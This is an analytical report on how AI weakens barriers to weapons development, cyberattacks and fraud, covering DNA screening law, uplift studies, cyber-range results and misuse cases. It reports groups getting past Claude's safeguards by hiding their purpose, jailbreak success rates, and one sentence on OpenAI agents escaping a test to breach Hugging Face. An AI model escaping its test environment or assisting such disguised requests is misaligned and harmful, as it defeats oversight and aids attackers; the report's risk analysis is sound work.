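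The remaining barrier at this step is screening. The supplier compares each requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and toxins, and checks that the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. Screening is a man-made barrier, and in much of the world it is voluntary for suppliers.

### Who has to screen DNA orders?

The United States changed its controls on synthetic DNA in November 2026. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes a White House policy under which anyone with federal funding for the life sciences will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that print it, from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, check its customers, report flagged orders and keep records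 for at least eight years. Violators can lose their funding immediately and stay ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

The federal screening policy does not bind privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, so it still leaves screening of their orders voluntary. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that about 25 per cent of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. A later president could revise the policy without Congress's approval.

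A law could make screening mandatory for everyone. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), a bill from Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, would have the Commerce Department write binding rules. The House has its own bill, and in mid-November the Nuclear Threat Initiative was still urging Congress to merge the two and pass the result. Industry is mostly in favour. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, helped organise an open letter supporting mandatory screening. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) lists among the signatories the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, as well as leaders of American companies that make DNA. The manufacturers have a commercial reason to want a law, because companies that screen must compete with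 others that avoid the expense.

EU law imposes no general duty to screen synthetic nucleic acid orders. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act, partly because national rules on screening were "divergent or absent". According to White & Case's *EU Biotech Act*, the act would impose screening and reporting duties on suppliers of certain high-risk products and would also cover benchtop machines. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) still listed it as a proposal in April 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU nations adopt stance on biotech law overhaul* (2026) reported that EU governments agreed a position on a companion directive in June, but the screening duties are in the proposed regulation. Until the regulation passes, screening is voluntary wherever national law doesn't require it. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the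 European Union* compares three options for Europe: voluntary guidance, a condition attached to EU research funding and procurement, and mandatory regulation. Current US policy corresponds to the second option.

Britain relies on voluntary guidance that the UK government published in October 2024. It asks suppliers to verify every customer's identity and request updated details every 18 months, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*. In August 2026, Internet Info Agency's *UK Plans Legislation to Regulate AI-Driven Gene Synthesis Amid Biosecurity Concerns* reported that the government was considering a law. This single news item is thin evidence, and even if it is accurate, the government was still far from passing a law.

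An international technical standard has existed since 2024, but *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* points out that no country has to adopt it. American purchasing power may have more influence. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) suggests that foreign suppliers may start screening because they want access to the American market.

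*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Joshua, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the 2030 targets of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder. More than 80 per cent of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If exactly 80 per cent of suppliers screened, and nine in ten of those recognised a particular sequence, an order sent to a random supplier would be refused 72 per cent of the time. But a buyer who knew which suppliers didn't screen could avoid refusal by ordering from them. Sentinel Bio therefore also wants governments and companies to keep would-be attackers unsure about which suppliers might let an order through. The American reporting requirement also helps, because a buyer whose refused order goes unreported loses only time.

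Screening software must also keep up with AI tools that design new sequences. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants Congress to authorise NIST to test the software against such designs.

### One model, four kinds of weapon

Most uplift studies cover only biology. The Amazon study by Gupta and colleagues, published in July 2026, also covered chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons. Radiological weapons spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. The study used the same method for every field, with separate volunteers for each.

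In three of the scenarios, volunteers played a lone attacker who had $7,500 and aimed to cause at least 100 casualties. In the fourth, they played a smuggler who had $75,000 and had to acquire nuclear material and take it across a border. None of the plans covered building a nuclear bomb. Each written plan had to cover the stages of its scenario, from acquiring resources to avoiding detection. At least two technical specialists and two specialists in terrorism, policing or military operations marked every plan, and another marker joined if their scores were far apart.

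Material uplift had to pass the same test as in biology, a significant and sizeable gain for both new and revised plans. The researchers set three further thresholds for review:

- Specialists had to rate the model's instruction as expert-level in at least 10 per cent of the AI-assisted plans.
- The model had to give interactive technical instruction in more than 70 per cent of them.
- The average estimated chance of success had to exceed a benchmark that the researchers drew from the record of real attempts.

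The model passed the instruction thresholds in every field, with interactive instruction in at least 96 per cent of plans. The other results differed:

| Field | Expert-level instruction | Above the historical benchmark? | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | On one of two measures | No |
| Biological | 19% | No | No |
| Radiological | 68% | On both measures | Yes |
| Nuclear (smuggling) | 26% | No | No |

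In the chemical group, specialists thought the model taught like an expert in more than two-thirds of cases, yet the volunteers' plans were not materially better than those of people with a search engine. Either the volunteers could already find what they needed online, or good teaching did not solve the problems for which the specialists marked them down. The group came closest to material uplift in the operational side of its revised plans, which concerns logistics and secrecy more than science.

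In the radiological field, the model did exceed the thresholds. Hospitals and industry already hold the material for a radiological weapon, and licences, guards and tracking keep it from unauthorised people. The study did not test how well those protections work, because nobody tried to obtain the material. Amazon then trained the model not to give the kinds of help that had caused this result, and updated its content filters. When Amazon repeated the test, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

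In the nuclear result, "no uplift" means only that AI did not materially improve plans for smuggling. The results in any of the four fields might have differed with another model, or with a volunteer who had more training or money.

### What Claude's users already had

Amazon's study did not cover missiles. No treaty bans them in general, but 35 governments restrict exports of missiles and their parts through the informal Missile Technology Control Regime. The best evidence about AI's role comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers accounts the company shut down between December 2025 and August 2026.

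One group, in northern Yemen, was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with an intended range of more than 2,000 kilometres, and a third family of missiles. It used Claude in place of human software engineers. The group ran several copies at once, with one writing the guidance and control software, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. Safeguards blocked many of the requests, but the group got some through by concealing what the software was for.

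The group then test-fired a guided rocket. The test appears to have failed, and within hours the group asked Claude why. Anthropic has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon.

Claude supplied software and engineering labour, but not the rocket. Anthropic reports the same division in its other weapons-development cases, including one in which Russian freelancers wrote software for a swarm of attack drones and loaded some of it onto real circuit boards. In all of them, the users already had the hardware and knew how to work with it. Material controls have already failed or never applied to such groups, and they may be held back by a shortage of engineers instead. AI can reduce that shortage quickly. Banning the accounts doesn't fully undo that help, because the Yemeni group had already built a simulation toolkit that runs offline without Claude.

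The five biology cases also involved people with resources. All were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm. Two cases involved grant applications for virus research. In one, Claude Opus 5 drafted the whole application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis, experimental design and statistical plan. A third researcher spent weeks planning experiments and analysing data on another virus. The other two used Claude for computational work on toxins.

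Claude could not supply laboratories, but some of these scientists didn't need it to. The application that took an hour described access to a high-containment facility, and the third researcher's group probably already had virus samples. Some still needed funding, and all of them still had to carry out the experiments. Anthropic judged that the third researcher had received mainly clerical help because its filters had pushed the work onto older, weaker models.

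Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar whom Gounder interviewed, said that the cases do not show what relationship, if any, the research had to a weapons programme. Scientists who use false accounts may be hiding something, or they may just want tools that Anthropic doesn't offer in their country. In 30 days of activity from institutions linked to hostile states, Anthropic found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

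The cases do show that material barriers don't stop people who already have access to the materials. A rule that keeps dangerous samples inside licensed laboratories stops outsiders, but not the people who work there. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* expects state-backed teams to gain relatively little from AI because they are already capable, but warns that even a small gain could matter more in their hands.

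### Export controls and parts that don't fit

Governments usually defend export controls as a way to deny a programme what it needs. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that the controls can also hinder a programme that gets equipment anyway. A secret programme that can't order a matching set of equipment has to collect pieces from many sources, and some turn out to be incompatible with one another or poorly suited to its purpose. The team must then do extra research and experiments to make everything work together, which exposes gaps in what it knows. This takes time, and a team that can't solve the problem may get no further.

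Counting the shipments that get through would therefore understate what a control achieves. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley wants to expand programmes that help countries strengthen weak export controls, including projects under UN Security Council Resolution 1540. She would also add on-site inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, because the prospect of a visit has been enough to interrupt weapons programmes before.

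AI could weaken both effects. Anthropic describes a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau who used Claude to look for intermediaries in other countries, draft enquiries that hid the real customer, and handle much of the routine paperwork. The operation was hard to spot because each request looked mundane on its own. The controls still raised the price of the goods, since the buyer faced the intermediaries' mark-ups, but Claude reduced the labour of getting round them.

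The Yemeni group used Claude on the second problem, fitting parts together, by having it adapt existing autopilot software to the group's flight computer. Engineers who could do that were once scarce, and export controls are supposed to create this kind of extra work. The failed test may mean that the parts still didn't work together, though rockets fail for many reasons.

AI can probably help less with biology than with mismatched software, which a model can rewrite and, for the most part, test in simulation. A biological procedure that works in one place may need changes in another, as the staff at Stepnogorsk found. A model can suggest changes, but somebody has to run the experiment to find out whether they work.

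### Renting a laboratory

Export controls on equipment matter less if people can run experiments without owning it. In a cloud laboratory, customers send instructions over the internet and robots carry out the work, so customers don't need their own machines or hands-on laboratory skills.

Language models can already write such instructions. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes three laboratory checks in which code from an OpenAI model correctly directed a robot to assemble DNA. BioMARS, a system that combines language and vision models with a two-armed robot, grew cells about as well as people did by hand and detected errors in its own procedure. Two earlier systems used GPT-4 to plan chemical reactions and run them on automated equipment. Experienced researchers set these systems up, so the results show that AI can take over steps of laboratory work in a lab prepared for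 it, but not that a novice could get the same result by renting one.

Renting reduces the cost of laboratory equipment, as cloud computing did for chips. It also involves a cloud laboratory operator, who receives the materials, keeps the machines and can read the instructions. As with a DNA supplier, the protection the operator provides depends on whether it checks its customers and their requests. These checks can replace the resource barrier that renting weakens, if somebody pays for them.

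People who buy their own robots avoid the operator, but they must pay for the machines and find someone to keep them running. American policy restricts one such machine, the benchtop DNA printer, which under the November rules must refuse any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use that NIST must approve. The printer resembles Surden's car that cannot exceed 100 miles an hour. Like the rest of the policy, the rule applies only to buyers with federal funding. Extending it to general laboratory robots would be harder, because a DNA sequence reveals a good deal about what the customer is making, while an instruction to move liquid from one tube to another looks the same whatever the liquid is.

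Automation does not produce fissile material, and a chemistry robot still needs precursors. In biology the materials are cheap, so more of the remaining barrier is skill and equipment, and automation could reduce the need for both. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* still describes physical execution as a substantial obstacle. If robots reduce that obstacle, protection will depend more on the companies that sell DNA and rent out laboratories, and on whether the law requires them to check orders.

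## What limits cyberattacks once AI supplies the skill?

A cyberattack requires only a computer, an internet connection and a target with a weakness, not chemical precursors, an enrichment plant or a laboratory. Serious attacks were rare mostly because few people had the skill to carry them out. Breaking into a well-run network took experts days or weeks. Attacking a power station or a waterworks also required an understanding of industrial control equipment that most hackers have never seen.

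A novice would have lacked all of this even if hacking had been legal, so these were resource barriers. But the missing resources were all knowledge or work done at a computer. A model with enough knowledge of networks can therefore carry out the attack itself, whereas in biology it can still only advise the person doing the lab work.

### From single exercises to whole networks

AISI has tested models' hacking ability since 2023, and grades its exercises by the experience a person would need. Apprentice exercises require one to three years in cybersecurity, and expert ones ten or more. Models completed apprentice exercises 9 per cent of the time in late 2023 and, according to AISI, 50 per cent of the time by December 2025. No model could complete an expert exercise before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed them 73 per cent of the time, according to AISI's *Our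 evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

A real attack combines many such steps, so AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must take over from start to finish. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a small company's network, and its 32 steps would take a human expert about 20 hours. Another, Cooling Tower, includes industrial equipment. Zero Energy, the hardest, has stronger security.

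| Reported | Model | Range | Complete takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 (open-weight) | The Last Ones | 1 of 10 |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

In April, Mythos Preview got stuck on the ordinary office computers in Cooling Tower, so that failure showed little about its ability to handle industrial equipment. The newer version succeeded a month later, which suggests that unfamiliar machinery no longer reliably stops a model, at least in simulation.

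Unlike The Last Ones, the Zero Energy network has no attack route planted by its designers. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models found a way through in every completed run without human help, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. However, a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), and no security team was watching the network.

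AISI also estimates the length of the exercises that models can complete four times out of five, measured by how many hours they take human experts. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or growing 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time had fallen to 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest exercises, which take experts eight hours or more, on every attempt, so the exercises were too short to find its limit.

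Developers' assessments have moved in the same direction. OpenAI's safety framework reserves the rating "Critical" for a model that can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, below that level, but in September 2026 it announced that GPT-6 Astra met it (Goryachev, 2026). In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking ability, reported no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, although it judged that the model could endanger real systems. The two companies may mean different things by "hardened", but AI still seems unable to break into the best-defended networks.

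### The novice no longer has to do the work

The best trial with human participants gave a reassuring result, but it was out of date within months. RAND ran the trial for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. In it, 157 people attempted three simulated attacks, half of them with chatbots and half without (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*). Hardly anyone completed the two harder attacks. On the easiest, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and by 5 for people with technical training. Novices who finished were 2.2 times as fast with AI. Most of these differences could have been due to chance.

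AI helped novices most in the early steps. Aguirre and colleagues think it gave them some basic skill and the motivation to keep going, more than it helped them throughout. The models' safeguards also hindered people. Half of those with AI met refusals, and 40 per cent of those people had to follow up at least three times.

RAND then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a tool in which the model runs commands itself. It solved each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that the people supervising it gave simple instructions containing no real security knowledge and stepped in mainly when a process hung. The models were newer than in the earlier test and also acted instead of advising, so the comparison cannot separate the two effects. This hardly matters for judging the barrier,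 because an attacker gets both changes together.

Novices in the biology studies often made poor use of good advice, and there are signs of the same in hacking. Hack The Box, a training company, compared 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 that did not in a three-day contest. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that experienced teams gained a good deal and weaker ones much less. This seems to contradict RAND's hint that novices gain most, but RAND's difference was not statistically significant, and the contest did not assign teams to use AI at random. Both results matter less once a novice can leave the whole task to the agent.

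### What an attempt costs

A model that succeeds only one time in ten can try again, since repeated failure need not mean that it lacks the ability. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* therefore recommends measuring the expected cost of a success. If an attempt costs c and succeeds with probability s, that cost is

E = c / s

If an attempt costs $50 and one in ten succeeds, each success costs $500 on average. An expert who needed 20 hours for the same job, at an assumed $100 an hour, would cost $2,000. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run on Zero Energy, and Thesis9 reports a cost of about $50 for the quickest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes.

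With a limit of 50 million tokens, an attempt at a single exercise cost AISI about $10 on average and always less than $60. For exercises that both models always solved, AISI paid $12.50 per exercise with Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

Compute still limits harder attacks. According to AISI, no model completed The Last Ones on a budget under 30 million tokens. The success rate rises with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling adds about the same number of percentage points. If a doubling adds five points, going from 20 to 40 per cent takes four doublings, or sixteen times the money.

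Attacking at scale also costs money. Almost anyone can afford one attempt at $50, but attempts on 10,000 networks would cost $500,000. Running Kimi K3 privately to avoid a developer's monitoring also takes a lot of hardware. TechInformed gives the model's size as 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes of memory even at half a byte each, the capacity of about 18 H100 chips. A criminal group can rent that many, but a teenager probably can't for long. So compute limits how many targets an attacker can pursue at once much more than it limits who can afford a single attack.

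### Campaigns against real organisations

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity that it later attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude against about 30 organisations and got into a small number of them, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Reveals it Detected and Stymied a Recent Cyber Breach*. The group misled Claude about the purpose of the work. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Attack Reveals New Risks for Industries and Regulators* reports Anthropic's estimate that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the operation, with people stepping in only occasionally.

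If that estimate is right, the same staff could run five to ten times as many operations. A state already has experts, so the benefit was the time AI saved them. Outsiders could not confirm the details because, as The Express Tribune pointed out, Anthropic published a narrative without the underlying technical data.

For a year after that campaign, there was little sign of a general increase in attacks. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that advises organisations on defence, saw software companies repairing flaws at record rates but no matching rise in attacks. This was still true in September 2026, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). But on 24 November the NCSC said it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

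In *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, Martin (2026) reports that the attackers were using software built for authorised security testing, together with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. One such tool was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) added that none of the weaknesses were new and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. This evidence suggests that AI is supplying labour more than rare expertise, letting attackers do what they already could, but faster, more cheaply and against more organisations.

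### Twelve hours at Anthropic

In October 2026 the security start-up Cathedral disclosed that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems. Anthropic runs a bug bounty programme, which invites outsiders to look for weaknesses under certain rules. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the agents found paths into sales, personnel and IT systems. The agents got in through business software made by other companies, according to *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* (Fadilpašić, 2026).

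The Washington Post reviewed Cathedral's draft report, and *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, relayed both sides' accounts. Cathedral had reached meeting records, salary and job offer details, and internal messages about advanced models. It concluded that ordinary weaknesses in office software can endanger even the most advanced organisations, and described this as a wake-up call for American companies.

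Anthropic confirmed the entry but said Cathedral had exaggerated what it meant for national security. It said Cathedral had first spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software. The agents saw some business contacts and basic account records, but no customer conversations, model code or weights. Anthropic also accused Cathedral of breaking some of the programme's rules and of not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral answered that it had kept its access to data to a minimum.

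These accounts are mostly consistent. The defences around Anthropic's most valuable assets held, but those around its suppliers' software failed. Each company has a reason to favour its own account, since Cathedral sells AI security tools and Anthropic asks customers to trust it with their data. Alex Stamos, the security chief of another AI company, read the report at the Post's invitation. He thought that Cathedral had found significant problems and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better, though every company that connects outside software has the same difficulty. Cathedral's staff are specialists, so the case shows how much time agents can save specialists but provides little evidence about how much they would help novices.

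### From access to lasting damage

An attacker who takes over a network may still be unable to do lasting harm. In December 2015, hackers who had spent months inside Ukrainian power companies' networks cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers. Staff restored the supply within hours by operating equipment by hand. Backups, spare parts and staff who can work without computers limit the damage however skilled the intruder is, and AISI's ranges do not measure these safeguards.

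The ranges also have no active defenders, and at least two of them, The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, start after the attacker has gained a first foothold. Real networks are sometimes easier to break into than this suggests. The Record reports that in July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. But models are probably still weakest at long operations against defenders who respond. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* attributes that model's gap with the leading models more to trouble keeping a long operation coherent and recovering from setbacks than to missing knowledge.

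This limit is likely to weaken as models improve. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warns that Britain will face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

### Who notices, and who gets punished

An attacker can be caught in two ways. The target may notice and shut the attacker out, which is a built barrier, or the police may identify and prosecute the attacker, which is law enforcement.

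Models have improved least at avoiding detection. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on simulated network attacks and on finding and exploiting flaws, but only 52 per cent on evasion, where its predecessor scored 51. Poor evasion helps only organisations that monitor for attacks. Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of Cathedral's activity before Cathedral reported it, and Anthropic cut off access the same day. The Deep View's *How Anthropic models made easy prey of 3 enterprises* reports that Claude got into three companies during Anthropic's evaluations without anyone at those companies detecting it.

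Prosecution was already a weak deterrent for attackers who work abroad or for a government, and it will weaken further if attacks multiply and the number of investigators doesn't. AI developers can also catch customers who use their models for attacks, as Anthropic did when its routine monitoring found the 2025 espionage campaign. But no developer can monitor an attacker who runs an open-weight model on private machines.

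### How long does restricted release last?

Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview when it announced the model in April 2026. Like a model's refusal, this restriction is a rule backed by a barrier the company built. Anthropic enforces it by keeping the weights on its own servers and checking users' accounts. People without an account can't use the model's abilities, but only for as long as the policy lasts.

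OpenAI chose a looser version for GPT-6 Astra, which it released on 4 September. Goryachev notes that the model is switched off for business customers until an administrator enables it. According to OpenAI, when tested with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards), it refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, at least one in ten attempts would succeed 59 per cent of the time. Somebody therefore needs to notice repeated attempts. OpenAI does monitor use, and has trained the model to refuse more requests from accounts flagged as high-risk, but illegal resellers undermine this by hiding who the customer is.

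The barrier lasts until somebody publishes an equally capable model. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the cyberattack test The Last Ones. About four months later, anyone could download Kimi K3, which had completed it in one of ten attempts. In joint tests with AISI, CAISI (2026) found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack.

Completing a range once is a weak test of whether a model has caught up, though. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, it did not achieve the most serious result in any of the 41 tasks, while the leading models achieved it in an average of 20. Restriction therefore kept the ability to carry out such attacks reliably scarce for longer than four months.

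If open models stay four to seven months behind, one that matches GPT-6 Astra would appear between January and April 2027. Until then, the restriction gives defenders time to prepare, and its value depends on how they use that time.

### Do defenders gain as much?

Defenders can use the same models, and they have some advantages. They can inspect their own code, test their own networks without hiding, and get access to restricted models before attackers do. Sperisen and colleagues point out that tests that measure only attack leave out any help AI gives defenders.

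AISI used AI models to look for security faults in its own computing platform. One model used less than £150 in tokens to find a five-step attack that would have let an ordinary user reach other people's work and data. AISI fixed the fault. The whole project used less than £1,000 in tokens, but the main expense was people, because only the most experienced engineers could separate the important findings from the noise.

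Large software makers have gained far more. They now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, fixed more than a thousand in one month. These figures come from Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, as reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). If developers fix flaws faster than they introduce new ones for long enough, software will become much harder to attack.

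However, a patch protects nobody until organisations install it, and publishing it reveals to attackers that the flaw exists. Dave Chismon of the NCSC argues that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders can. An attacker loses little by crashing a stranger's server, but a hospital installing a patch has to know that its machines will still work afterwards, and somebody has to approve the interruption.

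Repair time matters because attackers can exploit known flaws before organisations fix them. Verizon's 2025 *Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations fully repaired only about 54 per cent of the flaws studied in their internet-facing devices over a year, and the median repair took 32 days. The Deep View cites a figure from the security company CrowdStrike that attackers hit 88 per cent of known flaws within two days, though this presumably counts only flaws that attackers use at all.

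Suppose that organisations install a repair at a steady rate, so that half of those still exposed do so every m days. The share still exposed after t days is

2^(−t/m)

With a median time to install a repair of 32 days, 96 per cent are still exposed after two days, even if everyone installs it eventually. If AI made organisations eight times as fast, the median would be four days and 71 per cent would still be exposed after two. Getting that share down to 10 per cent would require a median of about 14 hours.

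So defenders do not yet gain as much as attackers, at least where each organisation has to install its own repairs. Defenders of phones and cloud services come much closer to matching attackers' gains, because the makers can install updates for everyone. After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC advised organisations to install repairs within hours and to disconnect anything that doesn't need to be on the internet, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Many factories and hospitals can't install repairs that quickly, but they can disconnect those systems.

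## What limits fraud, sexual deepfakes and mass persuasion?

Fraudsters, propagandists and people who make sexual images of others without consent mostly need a convincing voice, picture or text, whereas someone who attacks a computer network has to get past its defences. Until recently, making these took scarce labour. Imitating a particular person's voice took a skilled mimic, faking a realistic photograph took hours of expert editing, and a propaganda campaign needed a staff of writers. The Internet Research Agency, the Russian organisation that ran fake American accounts before the 2016 election, employed hundreds of people. American prosecutors put the budget of the wider operation at more than $1.25 million a month.

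Software can now make a fake for a few dollars or for nothing. Nearly anyone could do it if the laws lapsed, so only rules limit production. Fraudsters also have to collect the money and propagandists have to find an audience, but someone who makes a fake sexual image of a classmate doesn't have to do either.

### A cloned voice for $150

In January 2024, an estimated tens of thousands of Democratic voters received a phone call in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in New Hampshire's primary. A political consultant, Steven Kramer, had paid a magician $150 to make the recording. The cloning service cost as little as $5 a month, according to *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025).

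Barrington and colleagues cloned the voices of 220 people and played short clips to 604 listeners. One group heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking. When one clip was real and the other was that person's clone, they said yes about 80 per cent of the time. They rarely confused two real people with similar voices. The other group judged whether a single voice was real or AI-generated. They recognised clones 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and mistook about a third of the real voices for fakes.

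The clips lasted about five seconds on average, and longer ones were easier to judge. The listeners had no reason to know the speakers. A mother knows her son's voice much better, but she may judge it badly when the caller says he has been kidnapped. INTERPOL's *Global Financial Fraud Threat Assessment* (2026) describes a rise in fake kidnappings that use AI-generated images of the supposed victim, and reports that ten seconds of audio are enough to clone a voice convincingly.

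In 2025, for the first time, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center counted complaints that mentioned AI. PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025* gives the total as 22,364, about 2 per cent of all complaints. The $893 million in losses was about 4 per cent of the $20.9 billion reported. Fake investments accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses. Calls from a supposed relative in distress, the best-known use of voice cloning, accounted for just over $5 million.

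These figures are almost certainly too low, because the FBI counted only victims who noticed the AI and mentioned it. But some of these frauds might have succeeded without AI. The trend in total reported losses reveals little about AI's effect. Losses rose 26 per cent in 2025, but according to INTERPOL they had already grown from nearly $4 billion in 2020 to $16.6 billion in 2024, an average of more than 40 per cent a year. They were growing quickly before voice cloning was common and haven't suddenly accelerated since.

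INTERPOL also states that AI-enhanced fraud is 4.5 times as profitable as ordinary fraud. The estimate comes from Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments. It may partly reflect that large, successful gangs are the most likely to buy AI tools.

### Getting the money out

INTERPOL finds that scam centres, the compounds from which gangs run online fraud, are spreading. They still use hundreds of thousands of people, many of them trafficked and forced to work, and the trafficking victims come from nearly 80 countries. This suggests that writing messages and talking to targets isn't the main bottleneck in fraud, because if it were, one would expect AI to be replacing these workers. But gangs that don't pay their workers have less reason to replace them, so they may do so slowly even if the software is good enough.

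Fraud also takes cooperation. INTERPOL describes fraud as cheap to start but the offenders as highly organised, and many rely on specialists to launder the proceeds. One South American group needed recruiters to find and impersonate victims, a technician to defeat fingerprint checks, and storekeepers to turn stolen credit into goods and cash. A chatbot can write the messages, but it can't easily replace accomplices such as the storekeepers.

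Banks can stop a payment if somebody warns them in time. In 2025 the FBI asked financial institutions to freeze $1.16 billion in 3,900 cases, and they froze 58 per cent of it. But those requests covered less than 6 per cent of the losses reported that year, and much of the rest moved by routes that are harder to block. Complaints involving cryptocurrency accounted for $11.4 billion, more than half of all losses. The payment barrier has weakened mostly for reasons other than AI.

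Fraud law hardly needed updating for AI, because it forbids deceiving people for gain by any method. But offenders are hard to catch, since many work abroad. Enforcement only partly succeeded even against Kramer, whom investigators identified within weeks. The communications regulator fined him $6 million, but a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of every criminal charge in June 2025.

The regulator also fined the telephone company that carried the calls $1 million. A telephone company is easier to find than an anonymous caller and has more to lose, so newer rules tend to focus on intermediaries. Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most people tricked into making a domestic transfer, up to £85,000, so banks lose money when they let a fraud through. In September 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asked for comments on whether its rule against impersonating businesses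 and government should also address how platforms promote scam advertisements.

### Sexual images of real people

Before AI, making a realistic sexual image of someone without their consent required skill with editing software, and making new photographic images of child abuse usually required access to a child. Now a person mainly needs an ordinary photograph of the victim, and most people have put some online.

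The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material and gets it removed, publishes the most detailed counts. According to IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026), its analysts identified 3,443 AI-generated videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. They placed 65 per cent in the most severe legal category, compared with 43 per cent of the criminal videos made without AI.

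The number of still images has risen less steadily. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the IWF found 6,310 in the first half of 2026 and 4,512 in the whole of 2025, so the monthly rate nearly tripled. But the IWF's combined total of images and videos grew only 14 per cent between 2024 and 2025. There were almost no videos in 2024, so the number of still images must have fallen from about 7,000 that year to 4,512 in 2025. The counts also depend on where analysts look and what people report. Changes in these could explain part of the latest jump in still images, but the rise in video is too large to be explained that way.

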